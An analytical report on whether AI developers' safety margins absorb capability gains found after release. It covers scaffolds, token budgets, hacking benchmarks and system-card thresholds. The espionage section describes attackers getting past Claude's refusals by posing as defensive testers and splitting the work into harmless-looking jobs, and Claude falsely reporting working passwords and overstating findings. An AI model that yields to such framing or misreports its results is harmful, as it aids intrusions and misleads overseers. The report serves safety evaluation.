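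Later scaffolds had less room to help because the models had become much better at these puzzles. In February 2026, Imbue (2026), an AI company, used a scaffold that evolves solutions over several generations to raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the public puzzles from 88.1 to 95.1 percent, at a cost of $8.71 per puzzle. This removed almost three-fifths of the remaining errors. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq's follow-up reached 75 percent with GPT-5.2 for under $8 per puzzle, about 15 points above the previous best system, but that comparison does not show how GPT-5.2 would have done without the scaffold.

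ARC Prize found that refinement scaffolds still tended to work in only one domain. It expects broader versions to be possible wherever a program can score the model's work. ARC puzzles suit the approach especially well, since a solver can test a proposed rule on a puzzle's examples before using it. ARC Prize also suspects that current models have seen many ARC puzzles in training, because Deep Think correctly used the benchmark's colour numbering without being told it. Such exposure would raise scores both with and without a scaffold, so it casts more doubt on the scores themselves than on the gain from the scaffold.

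### Hacking exercises

In March 2024 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved only 24 of 81 hacking exercises from InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level puzzles in which the solver searches a computer system for a hidden string of text. That December, a team from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported a score of 81 out of 85 in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024).

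Better elicitation accounts for only part of the difference between 29 and 95 percent. The Palisade team used a different model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with o1-preview to write the plans. It also allowed five attempts at each exercise and used a slightly different set of exercises.

Palisade's other runs allow a fairer comparison. In a basic scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 exercises at the first attempt and 43 within ten attempts. In the improved scaffold, with GPT-4o also writing the plans, it solved 79 within five attempts. The same model therefore solved 36 more exercises in the improved scaffold, a gain of about 42 percentage points, with half as many attempts.

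The improvements were simple. The agent reasoned before each command, made a plan, saw the full history of its work and had 30 turns instead of 10. The team also installed standard tools that had been missing when the model tried to use them. When the team undid these changes one at a time, the score never fell by more than eight exercises, so no single change explains the gain.

Turtayev and colleagues worried that OpenAI's models might have memorised some answers. When they asked an agent to submit answers without solving the exercises, it got nine right, though seven of these seemed easy. An agent based on an older model sometimes gave answers that belonged to other exercises. But memorised answers should help in either scaffold, so they don't easily explain the jump from 43 to 79.

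This was under-elicitation. Turtayev and colleagues call their techniques well known, and the most useful one, reasoning before each action, had been published by March 2023. Google DeepMind could have tried it a year later, and so could OpenAI. Turtayev and colleagues list OpenAI's report on GPT-4o among earlier work suggesting that such models were poor at hacking. However, nobody showed how much the same scaffold would have helped Gemini 1.0.

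Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), a team led from Princeton University, asked in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* what an attacker could do with very little money. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model with published weights, which solved an average of 58 percent of 36 InterCode-CTF exercises at the first attempt. With eight hours on a high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36, they raised this to over 81 percent.

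The best of their methods had the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure, using the record of what went wrong, and then start again. This worked better than repeating the task with the same instructions. The attacker must know at once whether an attempt has succeeded and be able to retry from the beginning, which is possible when studying a program on their own computer. A live system may lock an account or block the attacker after a few failures, so the improvement there has to come from preparation, which used more computation.

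Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful runs, which helped with new exercises too but changed the weights. The main result came from an unchanged model, but the baseline was a single attempt, so the gain combines better instructions with extra tries. The methods were adapted from known ones, so the result is mostly evidence of how much a quick test can miss. The team compared seven earlier studies and developers' reports and found none in which the model could rewrite its instructions between attempts. Two of the developers' reports were otherwise based on fairly thorough repetition, with 12 attempts per task for OpenAI's o3 and 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

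Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a co-founder of the security company Armadin as saying that the company's agents surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. This took additional training and human expertise, so the result doesn't show what an unchanged model can do.

### Larger budgets for hacking tasks

AISI and Irregular found that models from November 2025 onward could make productive use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as hacking tests usually allow. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks went unsolved at 10 million tokens but were solved at 50 million. Each doubling of the token budget raised scores by about the same number of points, so equal gains took more and more tokens, but scores reached no obvious limit.

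A small token budget hurts performance most on long tasks. A human expert would need about 20 hours to break completely into The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks. No model finished it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

AISI's figures also allow a comparison with the progress that new models bring. The rise from 2-hour to 14-hour tasks, when the budget goes from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, is equivalent to 2.8 doublings. AISI estimated that new models were doubling the length of such tasks every 4.7 months when tested at the smaller budget:

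*2.8 doublings × 4.7 months ≈ 13 months*

Using 20 times as many tokens with a released model helps about as much as waiting 13 months for a better model and testing it with the original number of tokens. This estimate is rough because both figures come from curves fitted to a limited set of tasks.

Not all of this is a post-release gain, because the same token budget was available at release. Small token limits were once reasonable, since older models tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes, and extra tokens mostly added cost. But a developer that kept those limits once its models could use more tokens was under-eliciting them.

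One improvement in AISI's results came from different model weights. McFadyen and colleagues explain that AISI received two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and only the newer one broke through both of AISI's simulated networks from start to finish.

### Project Naptime

In the best-known early demonstration, Google security researchers Glazunov and Brand (2024) used their Naptime scaffold to test a rival's model on CyberSecEval 2, Meta's benchmark of exercises with deliberately flawed programs. Meta had concluded that models were far from useful for this kind of work. Its test gave the model a program's source code and required an immediate answer, without letting it write out its reasoning or test its ideas.

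The Naptime scaffold let the model reason at length, browse the code, run scripts and watch the program with a debugger. On the exercises where GPT-4 Turbo had scored 5 percent in Meta's paper, Glazunov and Brand found that it scored 20 percent when given 20 attempts with Meta's prompt, and 100 percent when given ten attempts with Naptime. The scaffold clearly raised the score more than the extra attempts did on these exercises.

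In a second group of exercises, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper and 0.76 with Naptime, but only part of this 60-point gain came from the scaffold. Naptime had 20 attempts and a more reliable way of detecting success, and many exercises had an unintended easy solution. When the researchers removed the easy solution and gave both set-ups the better detector and 20 attempts, the model scored 0.32 with Meta's set-up and 0.55 with Naptime, a gain of 23 points. With a single attempt, the scores were 0.26 and 0.32, a gain of 6 points.

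Most of this was under-elicitation. Reasoning step by step and running code were familiar ideas by 2024, and Meta's format had prevented both. One extra sentence of instruction raised the score of one of Google's smaller models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 in the first group. But Glazunov and Brand had worked on Naptime since mid-2023, so a tester with little time could not have reproduced all of it. They also cautioned that every exercise contained a flaw in a known place, whereas professional researchers have to find the right place first.

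### A hacking campaign that used Claude

Real attackers also build scaffolds. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers ran Claude Code inside their own framework to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

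The hackers' framework kept track of the operation, divided it into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, partly because requests arrived faster than any person could have made them. The hackers mostly used ordinary, freely available security tools, and the custom part of their framework connected these tools to Claude.

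Anthropic's account is good evidence that a well-resourced group will put a released model inside custom software, but much weaker evidence of how much the software added. Anthropic doesn't compare the operation with what Claude could do in Anthropic's own tests, or with what the same hackers could have done without the software. People directed the work much more closely in cases Anthropic had reported that summer, but those were different operations.

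The hackers' success also depended partly on getting round Claude's refusals. They said they were doing defensive security tests, and gave it small jobs that each looked harmless. Claude's unreliability slowed them down. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results.

### Scaffolds that made little difference

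METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product beat METR's general-purpose scaffolds by more than chance would explain. If software around a model could easily add a lot, these two coding products should be among the best examples, because Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised them for their own models. Both products give the model long instructions, including advice to keep a to-do list, and Claude Code can also start extra copies of the model to search through code or plan.

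METR's records of the runs suggest some reasons. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, although there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan to the end, realised at the last step that the solution was poor and submitted it anyway. In several other runs, it wasted most of its limited queries on a script that did not print the results. A person watching would probably have caught such mistakes.

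The comparison was demanding because METR tested each product against whichever of its own two scaffolds seemed to work better with that model. Preliminary tests of both scaffolds on both models suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in the simple loop and GPT-5 in the one that votes on each action. The finding therefore means that a competent general scaffold already provided most of what these products offer on METR's tasks, not that scaffolds make no difference.

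The result agrees with METR's earlier checks of Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and of Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, none of which showed a major improvement. But METR thought small changes to the instructions might make both products moderately better. It also doubted that using OpenAI's specialised GPT-5-Codex model in Codex would more than double the time horizon, which does not rule out a sizeable gain.

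METR's measure is also too imprecise to detect small gains. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* criticises its wide margins of error and the small number of long tasks it uses. In a reply, someone from METR agreed that the margins are large and the long tasks too few, and wrote that Opus 4.6's true horizon was beyond what METR could measure accurately. A scaffold could therefore help the strongest models with very long tasks without METR's test showing it.

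Other comparisons of coding software have produced results similar to METR's. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that switching between coding agents changed the share of tasks a model solved by at most 8 percentage points, and chance could explain all but the largest of these differences. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A scaffold that doesn't raise a model's score can still make a capability much cheaper to use, so someone with a fixed budget could attempt many more tasks.

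Some evidence goes against the null results. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found tentative signs that scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark can beat Claude Code. They note that many of these scaffolds are still quite general in design, and they would like more data.

In Starace's test of general-assistant tasks, changing the scaffold made at most 6 points of difference for GPT-5.5, but 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7. The Opus figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have left more for a scaffold to add. The scaffold designs were already familiar, so even the large difference is a sign of possible under-elicitation rather than a post-release gain. Better results did not always cost more, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was both cheapest and most accurate on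 the harder tasks when it wrote a plan first.

Larger budgets do not always help much. On TerminalBench, which tests models on tasks done through a computer's command line, McFadyen and colleagues found that going from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens added only 1.3 points, though this was a small increase on an already generous budget and scores were still rising slowly. Their 12-point average gain in advanced mathematics is uncertain because it comes from just 12 problems and varied widely between models.

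The large gains and the null results can both be right. Many of the largest gains came when the original test was poor, or when the model could check its work and use what it learned. A coding agent that can run programs and read the results can already do the latter without any special product. AISI likewise found that more computation helps most where an agent can check its own work. The mathematical proofs fit this explanation slightly less well, because the model's own judgment was the only check.

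### AI research and biology

Public demonstrations are much rarer for the other two dangers that frameworks usually cover. For AI research, Brilliantov and colleagues' comparison of machine-learning agents is among the most direct, and it found no advantage in using elaborate scaffolds with frontier models. METR's null result is also relevant, because METR uses time horizons when judging whether a model could automate AI research.

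In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and considered the risk from automated AI research low. A scaffold that doubled the horizon would have raised it to 324 minutes, still within that range, so METR had already allowed for a model about that capable. But METR had not ruled out larger gains on open-ended research, which its tasks only partly resemble.

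There is even less evidence for biology. The closest finding in these tests is a null result on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that McFadyen and colleagues graded with rubrics written by doctors. Raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens improved the average score by 0.3 points, and all six models had stopped improving within the usual budget.

Repeated answers did raise scores on HealthBench, where the best of a model's submissions scored about 14 points higher than its first. But the models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a user would have to recognise the best answer to benefit. McFadyen and colleagues had another model choose in a small pilot, which suggested that this could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

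Answering a patient's question is very different from helping someone make a weapon, and these models had no tools. A scaffold with scientific software might help more with a task whose results a program can check. Tests with novices or laboratory work are slow and expensive, and someone who found a large gain in this field would have good reason not to publish the method. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that no such gains exist.

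### The results compared

The last column shows the result of the dating test. "Known methods" means that the techniques, or close variants of them, were public when the developer could have tested the model.

| Source | Model and task | Technique | Result | Cost | Post-release gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yang | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mathematical Olympiad | Repeated grading and revision | 31.6% to about 86% | Many requests per problem; baseline used 32 attempts | Probably; no for GPT-5 |
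| ARC Prize | Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | Poetiq's refinement scaffold | 31% to 54% | $0.81 to $31 per puzzle | Yes, by two days |
| Imbue | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | Evolving solutions | 88.1% to 95.1% | $8.71 per puzzle | Doubtful; known methods |
| Turtayev and colleagues | GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF | Reasoning, planning, tools, more turns | 43 to 79 of 85 exercises | Five attempts, against ten for the baseline | No; known methods |
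| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, InterCode-CTF | Rewriting instructions after failures | 58% to over 81% | Under $36 | No; known methods |
| AISI | Best current models, hacking tasks | 20 times as many tokens | 2-hour to 14-hour tasks | About $10 per run in earlier tests | No new technique |
| Glazunov and Brand | GPT-4 Turbo, CyberSecEval 2 | Reasoning and tools | 0.20 to 1.00 in one group; 0.32 to 0.55 in another | 20 attempts on both sides | Mostly no; known methods |
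| Anthropic | Claude, real intrusions | Attackers' own framework | A handful of successes among about 30 targets | Unknown | Cannot tell; no baseline |
| METR | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, time horizon | Claude Code and Codex | No significant change | 8 million and 16 million tokens | No gain found |
| *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* | Two models, coding tasks | Switching coding agents | 0 to 8 points | Up to 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task | No clear gain |
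| Starace | Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, assistant tasks | Switching scaffolds | 14 to 28 points for Opus; at most 6 for GPT-5.5 | Varied; the best scaffold was sometimes the cheapest | No; known methods |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Six models, HealthBench | Larger token budget | 0.3 points | 16,000 to 10 million tokens | No gain found |

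## Whether the margins absorbed the gains

Outsiders have got more capability out of some released models than earlier tests did, but that alone doesn't show that a developer's margin failed. Judging a margin requires comparing its size with the later gain, for the same model and the same danger. Developers have published little of the data needed for this comparison.

### What a verdict needs

Each case gets one of three verdicts. The margin *absorbed* the gain if the unchanged model stays below the threshold when someone runs it with the new technique. The gain *exceeded* the margin if the model reaches or passes the threshold. The case is *undecidable* if the public evidence fits either outcome.

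Judging whether a margin absorbed a later gain requires knowing which version of the framework was in force when the developer released the model, because that version sets the threshold and describes the margin's purpose. It also requires knowing how far the model's tested capability was from the threshold and how much that same capability later improved.

Rough figures can be enough to show whether a margin has held. If a developer can show that a model was at least 20 points below a threshold, and the most anyone has since added is 10, the margin has held. It is simpler to rerun the developer's own test with the new technique and see whether the model crosses the threshold, because nobody then has to measure the distance and the gain separately.

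An "absorbed" verdict covers only the techniques people have tried so far. An "exceeded" verdict doesn't require harm, since a model could be over a threshold for months before anyone misused it. The test doesn't apply if the framework has no threshold for the danger in question, or if the model already has the safeguards that crossing the threshold would require.

### Anthropic's 2024 disclosure

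Anthropic came closest to reporting on one of its own margins in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under version 1.0 of its policy. It disclosed that some tests had not used chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N, in which a model makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best. Both techniques were already standard, so omitting them was under-elicitation rather than a post-release gain, but it used up the same margin.

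When Anthropic announced the new policy, it wrote that these techniques might have slightly improved performance and that its models were still sufficiently far from the thresholds. A critic objected online that this disclosure was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's belief that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. A member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied that the under-elicitation had been significant, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that they were unlikely to cross them even with better elicitation.

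"Slightly better" and "significant" are very different estimates of the same shortfall, and the second requires a much wider safety margin. Extra attempts alone can make a large difference, as they did in Palisade Research's hacking exercises.

The employee was probably right about how far the models were from the threshold, and the critic also thought the risk of crossing it was low. But neither the announcement nor the reply gave that distance or the scores the models would have reached with the missing techniques. In one domain, Anthropic had no test designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The margin probably absorbed the shortfall, but the public evidence is not enough to decide.

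The same exchange included an argument about where the threshold was. In its report on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic had described success on half of five autonomy tasks as a "yellow line", a warning that comes before the real danger level. The critic read version 1.0 of the policy as making that success rate the ASL-3 threshold itself, but withdrew the charge after another reader pointed out that the policy called its five tasks placeholders. Even people who had studied the policy closely disagreed about this, so an ordinary reader had little chance of working out how far below the threshold a model was.

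### Precautionary ratings

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could seriously help a novice make a weapon, because the models' knowledge of the subject kept improving. It had not concluded that the model could do this. It added that testing for such abilities is difficult and takes longer as a model approaches a threshold.

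These reasons concern what the tests could establish in May 2025, not what people might build later. But Anthropic's policy also required it to consider later techniques, because it could keep a model at ASL-2 only by showing that the model wouldn't reach a threshold without surprising advances. If a company can't show that a model is below the threshold today, it can't show that the model will still be below it next year.

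Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day as Opus 4, with ordinary ASL-2 protections. Sonnet 4 is a better test of the margin than Opus 4 because its safety depended on staying below the threshold. To tell whether the margin was large enough, someone would have to run Anthropic's weapons tests on Sonnet 4 with 2026 scaffolds. No such result is public, so this case can't be settled either.

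In August 2025, OpenAI took the same kind of precaution with gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5. It treated the model as High for biology and chemistry, as it had done with its ChatGPT agent. It wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out. In March, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model to which OpenAI applied High cyber safeguards.

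OpenAI did not give future techniques as the reason in any of these explanations. Uncertainty about elicitation is easier to see in how it scores its tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model's results with four indicative scores for the High threshold in biology. Because Astra refuses many of the questions, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. Astra's unadjusted scores were above the threshold on two of the four tests. Its adjusted scores were above it on three, because its result on tacit laboratory knowledge rose from 63 to 90 percent, against a threshold of 80. OpenAI then rated the model High as a precaution.

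Counting refusals as successes is a sound way to allow for ability that testers know they have missed, but it doesn't account for questions that Astra answered wrongly and might answer correctly with a better scaffold.

A model with High safeguards no longer needs a margin below the High threshold, but its rating may be precautionary. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes High as a conservative posture that early-warning results may trigger, so the rating alone doesn't show whether a model was over the threshold at release, reached it later or never did.

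The precaution in February also raises a question about the model before. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 about two months earlier without High cyber safeguards. AISI's figures for hacking tasks give a rough idea of how much extra computation would make up for two months. They put the pace of new models at 4.7 months per doubling of task length, and the effect of 20 times as many tokens (4.3 doublings of the budget) at 2.8 doublings:

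*two months of progress = 2 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 0.43 doublings of task length*

*extra budget needed = 0.43 ÷ (2.8 ÷ 4.3) ≈ 0.66 doublings ≈ 1.6 times as many tokens*

If these averages held for the two OpenAI models, someone using GPT-5.2 could have matched GPT-5.3-Codex at its usual budget by spending about 60 percent more on tokens. They may not have held, because GPT-5.3-Codex may have improved on GPT-5.2 by more than two months of typical progress. Matching GPT-5.3-Codex also would not prove that GPT-5.2 had crossed the threshold, since OpenAI wasn't sure that GPT-5.3-Codex had. Still, the calculation gives reason to suspect that GPT-5.2 had little margin left. Someone would have to run OpenAI's February tests on GPT-5.2 with a larger budget to find out.

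### Cyber misuse of Claude

In the espionage campaign of September 2025, attackers built their own framework around Claude and broke into several organisations. This looks like a capability gain found after release, but it can't show whether a safety margin was large enough, because Anthropic's policy at the time had no formal threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic had said cyber operations needed significant investigation, but had not named a level of ability that would require stronger safeguards.

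OpenAI did have such a threshold. It rates a model High for cyberattacks if the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Whether Claude in the attackers' framework would have qualified is debatable. Claude did most of the tactical work, and a shortage of skilled people is a bottleneck for attackers. But people still directed the operation and checked the results, so it was not fully automated.

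Even if the answer were yes, there is no baseline for Claude without the framework, so Claude might already have been over OpenAI's threshold at release.

### Distances in the newest system cards

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra comes closest to giving the model's distance from the next threshold, which is needed to judge whether a margin absorbed later gains. In biology, the threshold above High is Critical, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI uses four prediction tests to watch for this, and it published the score on each that would suggest a model is nearing Critical. Higher scores are better on every test except the last, where lower is better.

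| Test: what the model predicts | Critical threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a viral shell package | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 |
| Which mutations appear next in a virus that infects bacteria, and in its host's DNA | 9.40 or lower | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

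Astra is closest to the threshold on the viral shell test, where a later technique would have to improve its score by about 14 percent. OpenAI gave the model labelled examples, web search and a programming environment that ran on ordinary processors. Later users could give it faster chips and better biological software, but how much these would help is unknown.

OpenAI calls the four thresholds preliminary and says three were difficult to set. It consulted 14 outside experts on those three. It concluded that Astra was below Critical because the model reached none of the thresholds, but it gave no rule for a model that reaches one.

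The scores also weaken the usual assumption that older and cheaper models are further from a threshold than the strongest one. All three models in the table are below the threshold, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol was nearer to it than Astra on the last test, and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol was slightly nearer than Astra on two others. Some of these differences may be due to chance. OpenAI relied on a similar assumption when it exempted its smallest new model, GPT-6 Luna, from the Critical tests because Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the High tests.

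Progress also seemed to vary by task. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra before release, had models independently reproduce biological AI systems from published papers. Without its refusal training, Astra reached 83 percent of the published performance, compared with 69 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on most of OpenAI's four prediction tests, Astra had hardly improved or had got worse. Scaffolds help most with long tasks that a model does in steps, so a margin measured only on prediction tests could miss the gains a new scaffold is most likely to bring.

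A test's design can also produce a low score. One OpenAI test asked the model to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target. Astra scored 0 percent, against a threshold of 30. Exactly one protein in each set was right, but OpenAI didn't tell the model this. A model that knew could presumably score about 20 percent by picking one at random, so adding a single sentence to the prompt might have raised Astra's score two-thirds of the way to the threshold. Some unfinished versions of the model had inferred that only one protein was right from a label in the test software, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire the test, a process now under way.

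OpenAI rated Astra below High for AI research. In one test, Astra found the cause of about 32 of 41 real bugs (78 percent) from OpenAI's own experiments. OpenAI says this is below its indicative threshold but doesn't state the threshold in its discussion of the result. Astra could therefore have fallen short by anything up to nine bugs.

OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, as it does in its framework, but it compares Astra's scores with the Critical thresholds without allowing for gains from later techniques. Any such allowance would have to be built into the thresholds, and OpenAI does not mention one when it explains how it chose them.

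Anthropic describes a model's distance from a capability threshold in words, not numbers. In June 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 could help with known chemical and biological weapons but had not crossed the next threshold, which concerns novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is a warning that little distance may remain, but outsiders who find a gain with a new scaffold have no number to compare it with.

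Anthropic assessed that Claude Opus 5, released later, posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and so gave it the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8. This argument depends on the judgment about Mythos 5, so if a new scaffold took Mythos 5 over the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic would have to assess Opus 5 again.

Google hasn't published the gap between its alert thresholds and its critical levels, so outsiders couldn't tell how much a Gemini model could improve before reaching a critical level, even from a clear statement that it was below an alert threshold.

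### No known re-rating of a released model

No developer is publicly known to have raised a released model's capability rating because someone later elicited more capability from it, though some developments come close. The lack of a clear case is only weak evidence that no such gains occurred, because the frameworks rarely require developers to look for them or announce them.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks before releasing it, after further tests confirmed what the company had suspected in August. Testing can evidently change a model's rating within a month, and this could also happen after release.

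In September, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models to low, from very low, because models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The new evidence concerned how the models behaved rather than what they could do. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, but it based this on models it expected to build.

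In the most instructive case, the developer built the new scaffold itself. On 29 September, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI launched dots, agents that run continuously on the same model. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, can follow up on tasks by email or text message, and often hands work to other agents. OpenAI tested whether malicious emails could hijack dots, whether dots stayed within their instructions and whether they could evade monitoring. For biology and cyberattacks, it carried over Astra's ratings, referred readers to the original tests and reported no new ones.

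This is reasonable for cyberattacks, because Astra was already at the highest level and OpenAI's experts had let it work for 29 hours with up to 64 helper agents. In biology, the new scaffold might have moved the model closer to Critical, and OpenAI published nothing that would show whether it did. OpenAI gave dots no separate rating for AI research, although that was the one category in which Astra still lacked High safeguards, and long-running work with several agents could plausibly help with research. OpenAI notes that neither persistence nor teams of agents were new. Even so, it could have quickly run the existing tests instead of relying on an assumption.

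A month later, OpenAI took a different approach with a new life-science model. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has a section on each of the four Critical biology tests.

Recording a change to a capability rating would not have been hard. By the time dots came out, OpenAI had revised Astra's card several times, correcting its scores on a health benchmark and adding results from updated alignment tests. None of the logged changes affects a capability rating.

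### Why the record is so thin

The margins may have worked. METR and others found that new scaffolds add little to some strong models, which would leave little for a margin to absorb. OpenAI also did something close to a retest when it compared Astra with the already released GPT-5.6 Sol on new biology and cyber tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below all four Critical thresholds in biology. In a test of software defences, it broke through only one of 22 targets, while Astra broke through ten.

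That is the best public evidence that a released model was still below a threshold, but it doesn't quite show that the margin absorbed the gains. OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, so the weights may have changed. It reported results from its most demanding cyber test, the long runs with helper agents, only for Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol was also released too recently for people to have had much time to develop new techniques for it.

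Another possibility is that newer models arrive before anyone has a reason to improve the old ones. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the new model is rated High for AI research, unlike its predecessor. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol is rated Critical for cyberattacks, unlike GPT-6 Sol. Someone who wants more capability can usually get it by switching models instead of building a scaffold for an old one.

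This is true of ordinary customers but less so of attackers, who also care about how weak a model's safeguards are. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent, though OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. An older model can also be the better choice for someone who can pay for many tokens. In a test of web-browser software, GPT-5.6 Sol found 79 percent of the flaws with a large token budget, while the newer GPT-6 Sol found at most 66 percent.

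Old models also stay in use as fallbacks. When Anthropic's classifiers detect that someone is using Fable 5 for cyber work, the system hands the request to the older Opus 4.8. The protection therefore depends on how much an attacker can do with Opus 4.8, and a better scaffold for that model would weaken the protection.

The remaining explanation, that hardly anyone retests released models with new techniques, fits the evidence best. Skilled testers are busy with the next launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a typical schedule. SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered its first findings four days later and its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio found that an early version, with its outer safeguards off, rarely refused to help evade DNA-order screening, and OpenAI then provided a version that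 refused every time. This work was worthwhile, but it left the testers little time to retest models already released.

Frequent releases make this neglect look reasonable only while each new model stays below the threshold. In September, GPT-6 Astra was at most nine bugs short of the indicative score on one test. GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating for AI research does not show whether GPT-6 Astra would still be below the threshold with the scaffolds available in November.

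## Who answers for a gain made after release

Hardly anyone retests a released model when a new technique appears, partly because it is unclear whose job this is. The developer trained the model, somebody else built the technique, and a third person may combine the two to do harm. Being responsible for the gain could mean having to notice it and add safeguards, or having to compensate people who are hurt before that happens. A fair rule for assigning the first duty may not be fair for assigning the second.

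### Reasons to hold the developer responsible

A developer can expect a gain without knowing what will cause it. By 2023, better prompts, tools and scaffolds had all improved finished models, and several developers now warn in their frameworks that other people may get more from a model than their testers did. A company that has published such a warning can't plausibly say later that it had no reason to expect a gain. The size of a gain is much harder to foresee. Poetiq's scaffold added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score on visual puzzles, while METR found no significant gain from running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Foreseeability therefore supports a duty to leave room for gains as large as those earlier models have shown, but not for unlimited gains.

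The developer also profits from these gains, because a customer who uses 20 times as many tokens of a hosted model pays roughly 20 times as much, and a better scaffold makes the model worth buying for more tasks. It seems fair to ask the developer to spend some of that income on retesting. Profit is a weaker reason to blame the developer, because scaffold builders and customers benefit too, and a company that sold its model at a loss would owe the public just as much care.

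The developer of a hosted model can also respond to the gain by searching its records for signs of a new scaffold, blocking certain requests, closing accounts or withdrawing the model. Someone who has published a free scaffold can't take it back once people have copied it. Control is a better reason than foresight or profit for making the developer answer for a gain, because it applies even to a gain that nobody expected. Once the developer knows about the gain, it is best placed to reduce the risk. But a scaffold often runs on the customer's computer, so the developer may see only a series of requests. In the espionage campaign of 2025, the attackers made each request look harmless.

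### Reasons to limit that responsibility

A developer is still responsible for protecting against malicious people when one of them makes the gain. An attacker who builds a scaffold to break into companies is certainly responsible for the break-ins, but developers set thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks because of what such people might do with a model.

The objection is more persuasive when the builder meant no harm, because the question is then whether the builder should have checked for danger. Huang and Yang wrote their prompts to prove theorems. They had no practical way to check whether the same method would bring a model closer to a weapons threshold, since that would take specialised tests and a version of the model that rarely refuses, both of which developers have.

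Nobody can test a model with a technique that doesn't exist yet, and it would be unfair to fault a developer for failing to do so. But the developer can still set a safety margin at least as large as the gains its last few models made in the year after release. Once a technique is public, anyone can test it, so the developer no longer has that excuse.

A more serious worry is that open-ended responsibility would discourage companies from releasing models. If a company had to pay for any harm anyone ever did with its model, it might keep its best models for internal use, where outsiders couldn't examine them. Small companies would be hurt most. This is a good argument against unlimited liability for harm, but a weaker one against a duty to watch and respond, since the developer of a hosted model can end that duty by retiring the model.

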